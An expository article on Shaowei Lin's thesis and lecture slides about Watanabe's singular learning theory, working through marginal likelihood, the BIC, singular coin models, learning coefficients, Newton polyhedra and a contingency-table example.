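# Shaowei Lin's expositions of singular learning theory

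## What Lin wrote, and what makes a statistical model singular

Singular learning theory describes Bayesian learning in statistical models where many parameter values can give the same probability distribution. Neural networks and many models with hidden variables are like this. Sumio Watanabe of the Tokyo Institute of Technology developed the theory from the late 1990s on. The parameter spaces of such models contain singularities, places where a curve or surface crosses itself or comes to a point, and Watanabe notes in *Two birational invariants in statistical learning theory* that conventional statistical theory does not apply there. He solved this problem using a theorem from algebraic geometry, proved by Heisuke Hironaka in 1964, that a suitable change of coordinates can always untangle a singularity. Windisch (2026), in *singular learning theory 2026*, the homepage of a lecture course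 at KU Leuven, describes the result as an extension of the large-sample theory of Bayesian statistics from "regular" models to general ones. The mathematician Shaowei Lin wrote his doctoral thesis on how to carry out the theory's calculations, with some help from Watanabe, and between 2011 and 2013 he explained the theory to statisticians, algebraic geometers and a class of undergraduates.

### Lin's texts

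The fullest of them is Lin's thesis, *Algebraic Methods for Evaluating Integrals in Bayesian Statistics* (2011), which he finished at Berkeley under Bernd Sturmfels. It studies a kind of integral that Bayesian statisticians need but can rarely compute. One chapter gives exact methods for small samples, and most of the rest concerns approximations for large ones. The first chapter also introduces Watanabe's theory. Watanabe's method requires a change of coordinates for a function full of logarithms, and the general algorithms for finding one need a great deal of computation on such functions. Lin proved that for a large class of models it is enough to work with polynomials instead. In the acknowledgments he credits Watanabe with teaching him to approximate the original function by a sum of squares.

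Nearly everything else is slides. Lin's *What is Singular Learning Theory?* (2011) is from a statistics seminar at McGill University on 23 September 2011, which Lin (2011) announced as a basic introduction to Watanabe's 2009 textbook. A second *What is Singular Learning Theory?* (2011) followed at the University of Chicago in November. On 12 December he spoke at an American Institute of Mathematics workshop on the theory. *AIM 2011 Singular Learning Theory slides* (2011) lists Watanabe as speaking the next day, so Lin could assume a good deal of background. His slides, *Singular Learning Theory* (2011), begin with an integral in two variables, posed as an "appetizer", and show that the standard approximation fails on it. Only a supplementary last slide connects the integral to statistics, by tracing it back to a model of coin tossing.

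Lin's *What is Singular Learning Theory?* (2012), a talk at the University of Washington on 16 April, reverses the order and opens with a table of 132 schizophrenic patients, sorted by recovery time and by how often relatives visited. The question is whether recovery time and frequency of visits are independent, or whether explaining the table requires two hidden groups of patients. This order is probably better for newcomers, because it introduces the mathematics as the answer to a question that somebody had actually asked. Lin gave a further talk, *The Algebraic Geometry of Singular Learning Theory* (2012), at Pennsylvania State University in June.

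The undergraduate course ran from 21 to 25 May 2013, after Lin had moved to the Institute for Infocomm Research in Singapore. It was one of several mini-courses at a summer school on singularities, and the University of Notre Dame's *Undergraduate Summer School Mini-Courses* (2013) lists four days of problems and three sets of slides for it. The course required no statistics, though the school expected some abstract algebra. The second set of slides, Lin's *Singular Learning Theory* (2013), starts from the same appetizer integral, explains how to handle the case where the function in the exponent is a single product of powers, and shows how a change of coordinates reduces other cases to that one. It introduces statistical models only after this. The later slides introduce ideals (sets of polynomials closed under addition and under multiplication by any polynomial) and a way to read the answer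 from a plot of exponents. Lin leaves two such readings as exercises, one for an ordinary regular model and one for the coin-tossing integral. The slides end with a worked session in Macaulay2, a computer algebra program, on a model of the same form as the one for the patients.

*Singular Learning*, a page on Lin's website, collects most of this material. Lin calls the collection "personal resources", and it is best used as such, with Watanabe's textbook, to which he refers readers for more. These are a mathematician's notes, as compressed as slides, with theorems in place of arguments and an occasional slip. The exceptions are the thesis and a later research article, Lin's *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (2017). All of this material predates the interest of AI alignment researchers. Lin (2023), *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment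 Summit 2023*, announced two weeks of tutorials and talks for them. His blog posts from 2020 on are mostly about relative information, his later name for the divergence defined below.

### Two ways to score a model

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions p(x|ω), one for each value of a parameter ω. The parameter is a list of one or more numbers, d in total, and ranges over some region Ω. The likelihood of ω given N independent observations is the probability (or probability density) of those observations under p(x|ω), which is a product of N factors, one for each observation.

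The simplest way to compare two models is by their maximum likelihood, which is the likelihood at the best ω in each. But if one model contains the other, the larger always does at least as well, because it includes every distribution in the smaller one. Choosing models this way therefore leads to overfitting.

A Bayesian statistician also needs a prior, a probability distribution φ(ω) over the parameters that expresses what one believes before seeing the data. The score is then the marginal likelihood, which is the likelihood averaged over all parameters with the prior as weight:

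$$p(x_1,\dots,x_N)=\int_\Omega p(x_1|\omega)\cdots p(x_N|\omega)\,\varphi(\omega)\,d\omega$$

The marginal likelihood is the probability of the data given the model and the prior, without fixing a parameter. By Bayes' rule, a model's probability after seeing the data is proportional to its probability beforehand times its marginal likelihood. So if two models are equally probable beforehand, the one with the higher marginal likelihood is more probable afterward.

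Lin's thesis illustrates the difference with 100 tosses of a coin, 53 heads and 47 tails. Model M1 is a fair coin. It has no parameter to tune, so there is nothing to maximize or to average, and both scores equal (1/2)^100, or 7.89 × 10^-31. (The number is tiny because it is the probability of one particular sequence of 100 results. Only the ratios between models matter.)

Model M2 is a coin that lands heads with an unknown probability ω between 0 and 1. Its likelihood is ω^53 (1 − ω)^47, which is highest at ω = 0.53, the observed frequency, and the maximum is 9.45 × 10^-31. That beats the fair coin, as it had to, since M2 with ω = 1/2 is M1. For the marginal likelihood Lin takes the uniform prior, in which every ω counts equally:

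$$\int_0^1 \omega^{53}(1-\omega)^{47}\,d\omega \approx 1.17\times 10^{-31}$$

Now the fair coin is ahead by a factor of about 6.7, so we would pick M1 by marginal likelihood but M2 by maximum likelihood.

This is because most values of ω explain the data badly. The likelihood is about 1/30 of its peak at ω = 0.4 and about 1/90,000 at ω = 0.3. Averaged over the whole interval, it is roughly an eighth of the peak. M2 gains a little from its best parameter but loses much more from the poor ones. The result also agrees with common sense. A fair coin tossed 100 times lands at least three heads away from an even split about 60% of the time, so 53 heads is no reason to suspect a bias.

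A factor of 6.7 is only moderate evidence, though, and some of it comes from the prior. If we had expected any bias to be small and spread the prior evenly over the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, the marginal likelihood of M2 would be about 5.4 × 10^-31, only slightly below the fair coin's. The marginal likelihood always depends on the prior as well as the model.

Lin mentions cross-validation as another guard against overfitting. In this method, one fits each model on part of the data and checks what probability it gives to the rest. (Lin writes that one should pick the model that minimizes this probability, but the word should be "maximizes".) His thesis, however, is about the marginal likelihood, where the way a model's parameters relate to its distributions matters a great deal.

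### Regular and singular

To say how far one distribution is from another, statisticians use the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Let q be the true distribution, the one that generates the data. The Kullback-Leibler function of a model is the divergence from q to the model's distribution at ω:

$$K(\omega)=\int q(x)\,\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x|\omega)}\,dx$$

For a coin, the integral is a sum of two terms, one for heads and one for tails. K is never negative, and it is zero exactly where the model matches the truth. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping the two distributions can change its value. The divergence from a fair coin to one that lands heads nine times in ten is 0.51, and in the other direction it is 0.37. K measures the evidence that one observation supplies, on average, against the parameter ω. If the coin is fair, K at ω = 0.6 is about 0.02. Over 100 tosses this adds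 up to about 2, so the true distribution typically gives the data a probability seven or eight times higher than ω = 0.6 does.

Suppose the true distribution lies in the model, at some parameter value. K is zero there and cannot go lower, so its graph is flat at that point and does not curve downward in any direction. The Fisher information matrix, the d × d matrix of second derivatives of K at the true parameter, describes this curvature. If K curves strictly upward in every direction, the matrix is positive definite, and data will in time rule out every nearby alternative at a predictable rate. If K has no curvature in some direction, moving the parameter that way hardly changes the distribution, or does not change it at all.

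Lin calls a model regular if it is identifiable, meaning that different parameters always give different distributions, and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite at every parameter. A model that fails either condition is singular. Neither failure is unusual, and the second can occur without the first. For example, if a coin lands heads with probability 1/2 + ω³, each ω gives a different distribution, so the model is identifiable. But the derivative of ω³ is zero at ω = 0, so the Fisher information there is also zero.

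In slides for the American Institute of Mathematics, Lin more loosely defines a model as regular if the Laplace approximation works for it, that is, if one can replace the peak of the integrand with a Gaussian bell curve. This definition is closer to what matters in practice, but it shifts the meaning slightly, because whether the approximation works depends on the true distribution. For the cubed coin, the approximation fails only if the true coin is fair.

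M2 is regular. Write a for the true probability of heads. Then

$$K(\omega)=a\log\frac{a}{\omega}+(1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-\omega}$$

and the second derivative is a/ω² + (1 − a)/(1 − ω)². At ω = a this comes to 1/a + 1/(1 − a), so the Fisher information of M2 at ω is 1/(ω(1 − ω)). It is never less than 4. (At the two ends of the interval, where the coin always lands the same way, it grows without limit, so strictly the calculation covers the coins in between.) Lin's thesis prints the constant 1 here, which is a slip, but a harmless one: regularity only requires the number to be positive.

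The third model, M3, adds something that the observer does not see. Somebody first flips a coin with one blue and one red side, which comes up blue with probability t. On blue they toss a fair coin, and on red they toss a biased one that lands heads with probability ω. They report only the result of the second toss. The probability of heads is therefore

$$p(H|t,\omega)=\tfrac{1}{2}t+(1-t)\,\omega$$

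with t and ω both between 0 and 1. As a collection of distributions, M3 is nothing new. Setting t = 0 already yields every coin in M2, so the two models have the same maximum likelihood on any data. They differ only in how the parameters map onto the coins, and that is enough to make one regular and the other singular.

To get the Fisher matrix of M3, one needs to know how fast the probability of heads changes with each parameter. It changes at the rate 1/2 − ω as t varies and at the rate 1 − t as ω varies. For any model of a single coin, the entries of the matrix are the products of these rates, divided by p(H) p(T). Where ω = 1/2 the first rate is zero and p(H) p(T) is 1/4, which leaves

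$$I\left(t,\tfrac{1}{2}\right)=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&4(1-t)^2\end{pmatrix}$$

The thesis has 8(1 − t)² in the corner, which is a second error, but it does not affect the conclusion. The important entry is the zero in the top left. When the biased coin is fair, it makes no difference how often somebody tosses it, so no amount of data will reveal t. M3 is also not identifiable, since all the parameters with ω = 1/2 give the same fair coin.

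Lin stops after showing that M3 is singular, but the example can be taken further. The matrix of M3 has a direction without curvature at every parameter, not just where ω = 1/2, because two parameters determine one probability. A coin with a 60% chance of heads can come from t = 0 and ω = 0.6, from t = 1/2 and ω = 0.7, or from any other point on a smooth curve through these two. This redundancy is mild because, near the curve, one can switch to a coordinate that moves along it and has no effect, and another that moves across it and sets the probability of heads. Discarding the first coordinate leaves M2.

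The probability of heads exceeds 1/2 by exactly (1 − t)(ω − 1/2). A fair coin, by contrast, therefore arises wherever ω = 1/2 and also wherever t = 1, since the biased coin is then never tossed. In the square of possible parameters, these are a line across the middle and one edge, which meet in a T. At the junction every entry of the Fisher matrix is zero, and no smooth change of coordinates turns the T into a single curve with one redundant parameter.

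If the observer also saw the color, the share of blues would determine t, the tosses after red would determine ω, and the Fisher matrix would be positive definite whenever both parameters lie strictly between 0 and 1. The model is singular because the first flip is hidden, which is why Lin told his McGill audience to expect singular models wherever there are hidden variables.

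## How the free energy grows with the amount of data

In the example of 53 heads in 100 tosses, the marginal likelihood of M2, the coin with an unknown bias, was about an eighth of its maximum likelihood. A standard approximation gives this fraction and how it shrinks as data accumulate, but it fails for singular models. The theory is easiest to state for the free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, so the model with the lowest free energy has the highest marginal likelihood. Lin calls the free energy the stochastic complexity.

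### The Laplace approximation and the BIC

Write the likelihood of N observations as e^(−Nf(ω)), where f is the average of −log p(x|ω) over the data. As N grows, this function concentrates around the minimum ω* of f. The Laplace approximation replaces f near ω* with its second-order Taylor polynomial. The integrand then becomes a Gaussian bell curve, which has a known integral:

$$\int_\Omega e^{-Nf(\omega)}\varphi(\omega)\,d\omega\;\approx\; e^{-Nf(\omega^*)}\,\varphi(\omega^*)\sqrt{\frac{(2\pi)^d}{\det H}}\;N^{-d/2}$$

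Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of f at ω*. Lin requires f to have a single minimum, away from the boundary, where H is positive definite and the prior is positive. For M2, the approximation gives 1.18 × 10^-31, within one percent of the exact value.

Taking minus the logarithm and dropping every term that stays bounded as N grows leaves

$$-\log(\text{maximum likelihood})+\frac d2\log N$$

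This is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz proposed in 1978. The penalty arises because the bell curve's width is proportional to 1/√N in each of d directions, so the share of the parameter space that fits the data well shrinks like N^(−d/2).

The Gaussian integral step fails for a singular model. If f has no curvature in some direction, det H is zero and the formula divides by zero. The bell curve becomes an infinitely long ridge, so its integral is infinite. The true integral is still finite, but its size depends on the higher-order terms that the approximation discarded. Lin gives the example of a model for a 4 × 4 table whose 13 parameters produce only an 11-dimensional family of distributions. Its Hessian is singular, so the Laplace approximation is undefined.

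The problem is not visible in the BIC, because the determinant is among the terms the BIC omits. One can still count the parameters of a singular model, compute (d/2) log N and get a number that looks reasonable.

### When the exponent is a product of powers

The simplest degenerate case has one variable. Substituting u = Nx^κ in the integral of e^(−Nx^κ) x^τ over positive x gives a constant times N^(−λ), with λ = (τ + 1)/κ. David Kewei Lin works through this calculation in *Understanding the fundamental integral in singular learning* as an introduction to Shaowei Lin's slides.

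It already covers the earlier example of a coin that lands heads with probability 1/2 + ω³. If the true coin is fair, the Kullback-Leibler function K is about 2ω⁶ near zero, so λ = 1/6, whereas the BIC would use 1/2. Even a million tosses only narrow ω to within about 0.1 of zero.

For several variables, Lin uses a theorem of Vladimir Arnol'd, Sabir Gusein-Zade and Alexander Varchenko. Let the exponent be a monomial, that is, a single product of powers, and let another monomial multiply the exponential. Then, for large N,

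$$\int e^{-N\omega_1^{\kappa_1}\cdots\,\omega_d^{\kappa_d}}\;\omega_1^{\tau_1}\cdots\omega_d^{\tau_d}\,d\omega\;\approx\;C\,N^{-\lambda}(\log N)^{\theta-1},\qquad \lambda=\min_i\frac{\tau_i+1}{\kappa_i}$$

and θ is the number of variables that attain the minimum. A variable missing from the exponent has κ = 0. Its ratio counts as infinite, so it never affects λ.

The integral of e^(−Nxy) over the unit square shows where the logarithm comes from. Integrating over x first leaves (1 − e^(−Ny))/(Ny), which is close to 1 when y is below 1/N and about 1/(Ny) above that. Integrating over y, the first range contributes roughly 1/N and the second (log N)/N. The region where xy is small has two long arms, one along each axis, and most of the integral comes from them.

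As David Kewei Lin points out, the domain in the theorem must be bounded, as it is in the thesis. The slides mistakenly state the theorem for all nonnegative values of the variables, but the integral of e^(−Nxy) over that region is infinite.

### Reducing other functions to this case

Few functions are monomials, but Hironaka's theorem on resolution of singularities says that every analytic function (one that equals its Taylor series near each point) becomes one after a suitable change of coordinates. More exactly, for a nonconstant f with minimum value zero, there is a map ρ from a new space, covered by coordinate patches, onto the old one. In each patch, with coordinates μ,

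$$f(\rho(\mu))=a(\mu)\,\mu_1^{\kappa_1}\cdots\mu_d^{\kappa_d},\qquad \det\rho'(\mu)=b(\mu)\,\mu_1^{\tau_1}\cdots\mu_d^{\tau_d}$$

where a and b are never zero. The determinant measures how much ρ stretches or shrinks volume, and this is where the exponents τ come from. The factors a and b affect only the constant C. One applies the monomial theorem in each patch and keeps the smallest λ, because N^(−λ) shrinks most slowly there. If several patches share it, the largest θ among them counts.

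Lin's slides plot e^(−Nf) for three functions of two variables, and the method gives the exponents of all three.

The first, x² + y², is an ordinary bowl. Setting x = u and y = uv turns it into u²(1 + v²), and the substitution has Jacobian determinant u. For u, κ = 2 and τ = 1, so λ = 1. With d squares, the same kind of substitution gives λ = d/2, which is the coefficient of log n in the BIC.

The second, (xy)², is already a monomial. Both variables have the ratio 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and θ = 2.

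The third, (y² − x³)², is zero along a curve with a sharp point, or cusp, at the origin. Setting x = u² and y = u³v gives u¹²(v² − 1)², with determinant 2u⁴. The ratio for u is 5/12, while the smooth parts of the curve, where v = ±1, give 1/2. (The substitution covers only part of the plane, but the rest gives nothing smaller.) The smaller ratio sets the growth rate, so the cusp determines it for the whole curve despite being a single point.

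The boundary of the parameter space can also affect λ. In an example from Lin's thesis, the function xy² near the origin has λ = 2/3 on the triangle where 0 ≤ x ≤ y, but λ = 1/2 on the triangle where 0 ≤ y ≤ x.

There is also a definition of λ and θ that does not mention coordinates, through the zeta function

$$\zeta(z)=\int_\Omega K(\omega)^{-z}\,\varphi(\omega)\,d\omega$$

For small z this integral is finite. As z increases, the integrand rises more steeply near the zeros of K, until the integral becomes infinite at z = λ, the smallest pole of the zeta function. For a monomial on the unit cube, ζ(z) is the product of the factors 1/(τᵢ + 1 − κᵢz), one for each variable. Each factor has a pole at (τᵢ + 1)/κᵢ, the ratio in the monomial theorem. If θ factors share the smallest pole, its multiplicity is θ.

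The zeta function and the integral of e^(−NK) are linked because both depend on how much prior probability lies where K is small. The prior probability that K is below ε shrinks like ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(θ−1), and the integral comes mostly from parameters with K below about 1/N. Since ζ does not depend on the choice of coordinates, every resolution gives the same λ and θ. It also follows that λ is always a positive rational number.

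### Watanabe's formula

Take N independent observations from a true distribution q, and write T_N for minus the logarithm of the probability that q itself gives to them. Watanabe's theorem, as Lin states it, says that the free energy is

$$T_N\;+\;\lambda\log N\;-\;(\theta-1)\log\log N\;+\;F_N$$

The first term is the free energy for someone who knows the true distribution. It grows in proportion to N and is by far the largest (about 69 for 100 tosses of a fair coin), but it is the same for every model, so it cancels in comparisons. The second term is the increase in free energy from not knowing the parameters. λ is the learning coefficient and θ its order, and both come from the function K and the prior. The third term slightly lowers the free energy, and is present only when there are ties (θ > 1). The last, F_N, is random, but its distribution converges as N grows. For a regular model,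 λ = d/2 and θ = 1, which gives the BIC.

The theorem assumes that q lies in the model and that the model, the prior and the parameter space meet some technical conditions. If q is outside the model, the free energy has an extra term proportional to N. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. After a thousand tosses, this term is about 20 for the fair-coin model M1, or 0.02 per toss, while M2's penalty for its one parameter is only about 3.5.

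The formula is also an approximation for large N and is not guaranteed to be accurate for a given sample. It cannot be used directly as a score, because λ and θ depend on q, which the statistician does not know. Later criteria try to get around this. According to *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2019), Watanabe's WBIC of 2013 works without λ, but for singular models its error can grow like the square root of log N. The sBIC of Mathias Drton and Martyn Plummer (2017) keeps the error bounded but needs the values of λ and θ, few of which are known.

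### Two integrals that are easy to confuse

Lin warns that the theory involves several similar integrals. Define

$$K_N(\omega)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\log\frac{q(x_i)}{p(x_i|\omega)}$$

This is the evidence against ω, per observation, in the actual data. Its average over all possible data sets is K(ω). Dividing the marginal likelihood by the probability that q gives to the data leaves the integral of e^(−N·K_N), which is random because the data are. The integral that the algebra handles is

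$$Z(N)=\int_\Omega e^{-NK(\omega)}\varphi(\omega)\,d\omega$$

which involves no data at all.

The two are not equal. If a fair coin gives 53 heads in 100 tosses, N·K is +0.18 at ω = 0.53, but N·K_N is −0.18, because 0.53 fits the sample better than the true value of 0.5. In this example, the free energy of M2 exceeds the first term of Watanabe's formula by 1.91, while −log Z(100) is 2.08.

The order of averaging and taking the logarithm also matters. Watanabe's theorem is about the average, over all data sets, of the logarithm of the random integral. For a coin that can land either way, the average of p/q is 1 for each ω, so the average of the integral is exactly 1 for every N. The logarithm of that average is therefore always zero and can't be used to find λ.

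It is not obvious that this average should grow at the same rate as log Z(N), and the explanation again uses resolution of singularities. In the new coordinates K is a perfect square, m², where m is a monomial, and

$$K_N=m^2-\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\,m\,\xi_N$$

where ξ_N is random noise that approaches a Gaussian process. The noise term contains a factor of m, so it vanishes wherever the model matches the truth. The integral comes mostly from parameters where m is at most about 1/√N. There, N times either term is of moderate size, so the noise can change the constant but not λ or θ. Lin suggests thinking of this equation as a central limit theorem for singular models.

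Lin also checked the predicted growth rate numerically on a harder model. Somebody secretly picks one of two biased coins and tosses it four times, so the model has three parameters: the two biases and the probability of picking the first coin. If the results look like a fair coin's, λ is 3/4, half the BIC's value of 3/2. Lin computed the marginal likelihood exactly for larger and larger data sets in the proportions a fair coin would give, and the free energy grew at the predicted rate.

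### The coin with a hidden flip

M3, in which a hidden flip decides whether to toss a fair or a biased coin, is simple enough to work out in full. Take the uniform prior and suppose that the true coin is fair. Substitute ω = (1 + x)/2 and t = 1 − y. The probability of heads becomes (1 + xy)/2, and

$$K=-\tfrac12\log(1-x^2y^2)=\tfrac12x^2y^2\left(1+\tfrac12x^2y^2+\cdots\right)$$

By symmetry it is enough to let x and y run from 0 to 1, so

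$$Z(N)=\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1(1-x^2y^2)^{N/2}\,dx\,dy$$

This is Lin's "appetizer". Near its zeros K is a monomial times a nonvanishing factor, so there is nothing to resolve. Both variables have the ratio 1/2, which gives λ = 1/2 and θ = 2, and the constant works out so that

$$Z(N)\approx\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\;N^{-1/2}\log N$$

This integral also has a closed form, which makes it possible to see how good the approximation is. The product xy is the only thing that matters, and integrating over its distribution gives

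$$Z(N)=\tfrac14\,B\!\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac N2+1\right)\left[\psi\!\left(\tfrac N2+\tfrac32\right)+\gamma+2\log 2\right]$$

where B is the beta function, ψ the digamma function (the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function) and γ ≈ 0.577 Euler's constant. At N = 100 the exact value is 0.367 and the approximation gives 0.289. At N = 10,000 they are 0.0657 and 0.0577.

The approximation improves slowly because log N should be log N + γ + log 2, or about log N + 1.27. With this correction, the approximation agrees with the exact values to within half a percent. Without it, getting the error below one percent would take more than 10^54 tosses. The higher-order terms in Lin's slides and thesis do not match the closed form, partly because they contain 1/log 2 instead of log 2.

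The table compares −log Z(N) for M3 and M2, again with a fair true coin, with the BIC penalties for one and two parameters.

| N | M3, exact | M2, exact | BIC, one parameter | BIC, two parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 2.08 | 2.30 | 4.61 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 4.38 | 4.61 | 9.21 |

The BIC ignores constants, so we should compare the increases from the first row to the second. M2's free energy rises by 2.30, which matches the BIC. M3's rises by 1.72, compared with 4.61 under the two-parameter BIC. M3 has more parameters than M2 and the same distributions, yet its penalty is smaller. A uniform prior on t and ω puts much more weight on nearly fair coins than a uniform prior on the probability of heads does, because a coin is nearly fair whenever t is near 1 or ω is near 1/2. For the actual sample of 53 heads, M3's marginal likelihood is about 3.3 × 10^-31, between M2's and the fair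 coin's.

Now suppose that the true coin is biased and lands heads with probability a > 1/2. The parameters that match it form a smooth curve, and K grows like a square as one moves away from it. So λ = 1/2 again, but θ = 1. Lin finds

$$Z(N)\approx\sqrt{2\pi a(1-a)}\;\log\frac{1}{2a-1}\;N^{-1/2}$$

The two-parameter BIC is also wrong here, since it has log N where the correct term is ½ log N. Counting only the one parameter that affects the distribution gives ½ log N. When the coin is fair, however, the BIC with this count still leaves out the log log N term.

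Lin argues that the singular case matters in practice even if no real coin is exactly fair, because the constant in the last formula grows without limit as a approaches 1/2. He sets a = 1/2 + 1/N and recovers the fair coin's N^(−1/2) log N, but with twice the right constant. A deviation of 1/√N is a better choice because it is about the smallest that N tosses can detect, and it also gives the right constant. For the first thousand tosses or so of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, M3's free energy grows almost as it would for a fair coin.

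## The real log canonical threshold as a measure of effective complexity

For a regular model with d parameters, the learning coefficient λ is d/2. Watanabe's formula has 2λ where the BIC has the number of parameters, so one can read 2λ as an effective number of parameters. M3, the coin with a hidden flip, has two parameters, but 2λ = 1.

If we make the upper bound on K 100 times smaller, the prior probability of the parameters that satisfy it falls by a factor of 10^d in a regular model and 10^(2λ) in a singular one, ignoring logarithmic factors. The exponent 2λ need not be a whole number. For example, it is 1/3 for a model in which a coin lands heads with probability 1/2 + ω³, when the true coin is fair.

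Algebraic geometers call λ the "real log canonical threshold" (RLCT) when they compute it from K. Lin's main contribution is a theorem that, for many models, lets us replace K and its logarithms with polynomials.

### Fiber ideals

The theorem applies to what Lin calls regularly parametrized models, which are built in two steps. A map u first turns the parameters ω into the parameters of a regular model, which then determine a distribution. These models include every discrete model, where u(ω) is the list of outcome probabilities, and every Gaussian model, where u(ω) contains the means and covariances. In most of Lin's examples u is a polynomial map, so the logarithms enter only at the second step.

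Let û be the value of u that gives the true distribution. The model matches the truth at the parameters ω where u₁(ω) = û₁, …, u_k(ω) = û_k, and these parameters form the fiber. The fiber ideal is the set of all functions formed by multiplying the differences u_i(ω) − û_i by other functions and adding the results. For M3 with a fair coin as the truth, the probability of heads minus 1/2 is xy/2 in the coordinates used earlier, so the fiber ideal is ⟨xy⟩, the set of all multiples of xy.

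For an ideal I generated by f₁, …, f_k, Lin defines the RLCT as the smallest pole, together with its order, of

$$\int_\Omega\left(f_1(\omega)^2+\cdots+f_k(\omega)^2\right)^{-z/2}\varphi(\omega)\,d\omega$$

The theorem is that

$$(2\lambda,\theta)=\min_{x}\;\mathrm{RLCT}_{x}(I;\varphi)$$

where x runs over the fiber and RLCT_x is the value for a small neighborhood of x. The minimum picks the smallest first entry and, among ties, the largest order.

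The proof is short. Because the second step is a regular model, K has a positive definite Hessian as a function of u. Near û it therefore lies between two positive multiples of the sum of the squares (u_i − û_i)², and two functions that bound each other in this way have the same λ and θ. The factor of 2 comes from the exponent. Lin raises the sum of squares to the power −z/2, where the zeta function of K has −z, so each pole is twice as large. The advantage is that a regular model gets the RLCT d, its number of parameters. (The abstract of the thesis leaves out the factor, and readers who compare Lin's numbers with Watanabe's need to watch for it.)

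The theorem also allows a change of generators, since the RLCT depends only on the ideal. One example is ⟨y − x², y⟩, which Lin uses to explain what an ideal is. Subtracting the first generator from the second gives x², so the ideal is also ⟨x², y⟩. We can then replace (y − x²)² + y² with x⁴ + y², whose variables separate. The integral of e^(−N(x⁴ + y²)) shrinks like N^(−1/4) · N^(−1/2), so λ = 3/4.

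### Newton polyhedra

When monomials (products of powers of the variables) generate the ideal, one can read the RLCT from a plot. Each monomial becomes a point whose coordinates are its exponents, and multiplying it by another monomial moves the point up or to the right. The convex hull of the points for all monomials in the ideal is its Newton polyhedron. The diagonal (t, t, …, t) from the origin first meets the polyhedron at t = l, called the distance. The RLCT is 1/l, so λ = 1/(2l). The order θ is 1 if the diagonal enters through the interior of a facet (an edge, in the plane) and 2 or more if it enters through a lower-dimensional face, such as a corner.

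Lin's example is the ideal ⟨x⁴, x²y, xy³, y⁴⟩, whose generators have exponents (4,0), (2,1), (1,3) and (0,4). The diagonal (t, t) meets the Newton polyhedron's edge from (0,4) to (2,1) at t = 8/5. The RLCT of the ideal is therefore 1/t = 5/8, and λ is half of that, 5/16.

A volume argument explains the rule. All four monomials are at most δ on a box with sides δ^(3/8) and δ^(1/4), which has area δ^(5/8). No other choice of exponents gives a box whose area shrinks more slowly. K behaves like the square of the generators, so K is below ε where the generators are below about √ε. Substituting √ε for δ gives an area of ε^(5/16).

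The prior can change the RLCT. Suppose it is proportional to x near the solution, so that it vanishes there. The walk then follows the direction (2, 1) instead of the diagonal and reaches the corner (2, 1) at t = 1. Lin finds that the RLCT rises to 1, with order 2, so λ becomes 1/2. This happens only because the prior vanishes. Multiplying a prior by any smooth positive function leaves λ and θ unchanged.

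For other ideals the rule gives only an upper bound. The ideal ⟨x + y, y²⟩ contains functions in which x and y appear to the first power, so the plot gives only the bound λ ≤ 1. Changing coordinates to u = x + y and y turns the ideal into ⟨u, y²⟩, and the plot then gives the true value, 3/4. Lin proves that the rule is exact for a wider class of ideals that includes the monomial ones, but one must often find good coordinates first.

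### Redundant parameters and flat minima

A model can have a λ below d/2 for two different reasons.

One is redundancy. If the fiber is a curve or a surface, moving along it leaves the distribution unchanged, and only moving off it changes the distribution. The number of directions off the fiber is its codimension, d minus its dimension. Watanabe proved that λ is at most half the codimension. Near a smooth point of the fiber that lies inside the parameter space, where the prior is positive, K grows at most like the squared distance from the fiber. K is therefore below ε throughout a tube of radius proportional to √ε. The tube's volume is proportional to ε raised to half the codimension, and the full region where K is below ε is at least as large. M3 attains this bound when the true coin is biased. Its fiber is then a smooth curve in a square, so the codimension is 1 and λ = 1/2.

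A flat minimum can also lower λ. In the example with four monomials, the only solution is x = y = 0, so neither parameter is redundant. The codimension is 2, and Watanabe's bound gives λ ≤ 1, the value for a regular model with two parameters. The actual value of 5/16 is much lower because K rises so slowly around the solution. A single sharp point on a fiber can have the same effect, as in the earlier example (y² − x³)², where the cusp lowers λ from 1/2 to 5/12.

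Lin gives an upper bound on λ that reflects some of this flatness. Let r be the rank of the matrix of first derivatives of the generators at a solution, which is the number of independent directions in which the distribution changes to first order. Then λ ≤ (r + d)/4. Each of these r directions contributes at most 1/2, and each of the other d − r contributes at most 1/4, since K grows no faster than the fourth power of the distance in those directions. For the four monomials, r is 0 and the bound is 1/2.

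Using the dimension of the set of distributions instead of the number of parameters corrects for ordinary redundancy, but correcting for flatness requires the algebra.

### The table of 132 patients

Lin's main statistical example is the table of schizophrenic patients:

| Visits by relatives | 2 to 10 years | 10 to 20 years | 20 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularly | 43 | 16 | 3 |
| Rarely | 6 | 11 | 10 |
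| Never | 9 | 18 | 16 |

In the model with two hidden groups, a patient belongs to the first with probability t. The first group has row probabilities a and column probabilities b, the second has c and d, and rows and columns are independent within each group. Each of these four lists has two free numbers, so with t there are nine parameters. The probability of a cell is

$$p_{ij}=t\,a_i b_j+(1-t)\,c_i d_j$$

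*Marginal Likelihood Integrals for Mixtures of Independence Models* (Lin, Sturmfels and Xu, 2009) gives algorithms that compute such integrals exactly for small samples. The likelihood is a polynomial, so one can expand it into monomials, integrate each as a ratio of factorials and add the results. For this table, with a uniform prior, the exact marginal likelihood is a fraction whose numerator has more than 140 digits, and the free energy is 273.19.

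To approximate the marginal likelihood, Lin first finds the best-fitting table in the model, whose cell counts all differ from the data by at most about 0.13 patients. Its negative log-likelihood is 258.82. Treating this table as the true distribution gives λ = 7/2 and θ = 1.

| Method | Penalty | Free energy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | | 273.19 |
| Learning coefficient | (7/2) log N | 275.91 |
| BIC, Lin's figure | (8/2) log N | 278.36 |
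| BIC, nine parameters | (9/2) log N | 280.80 |

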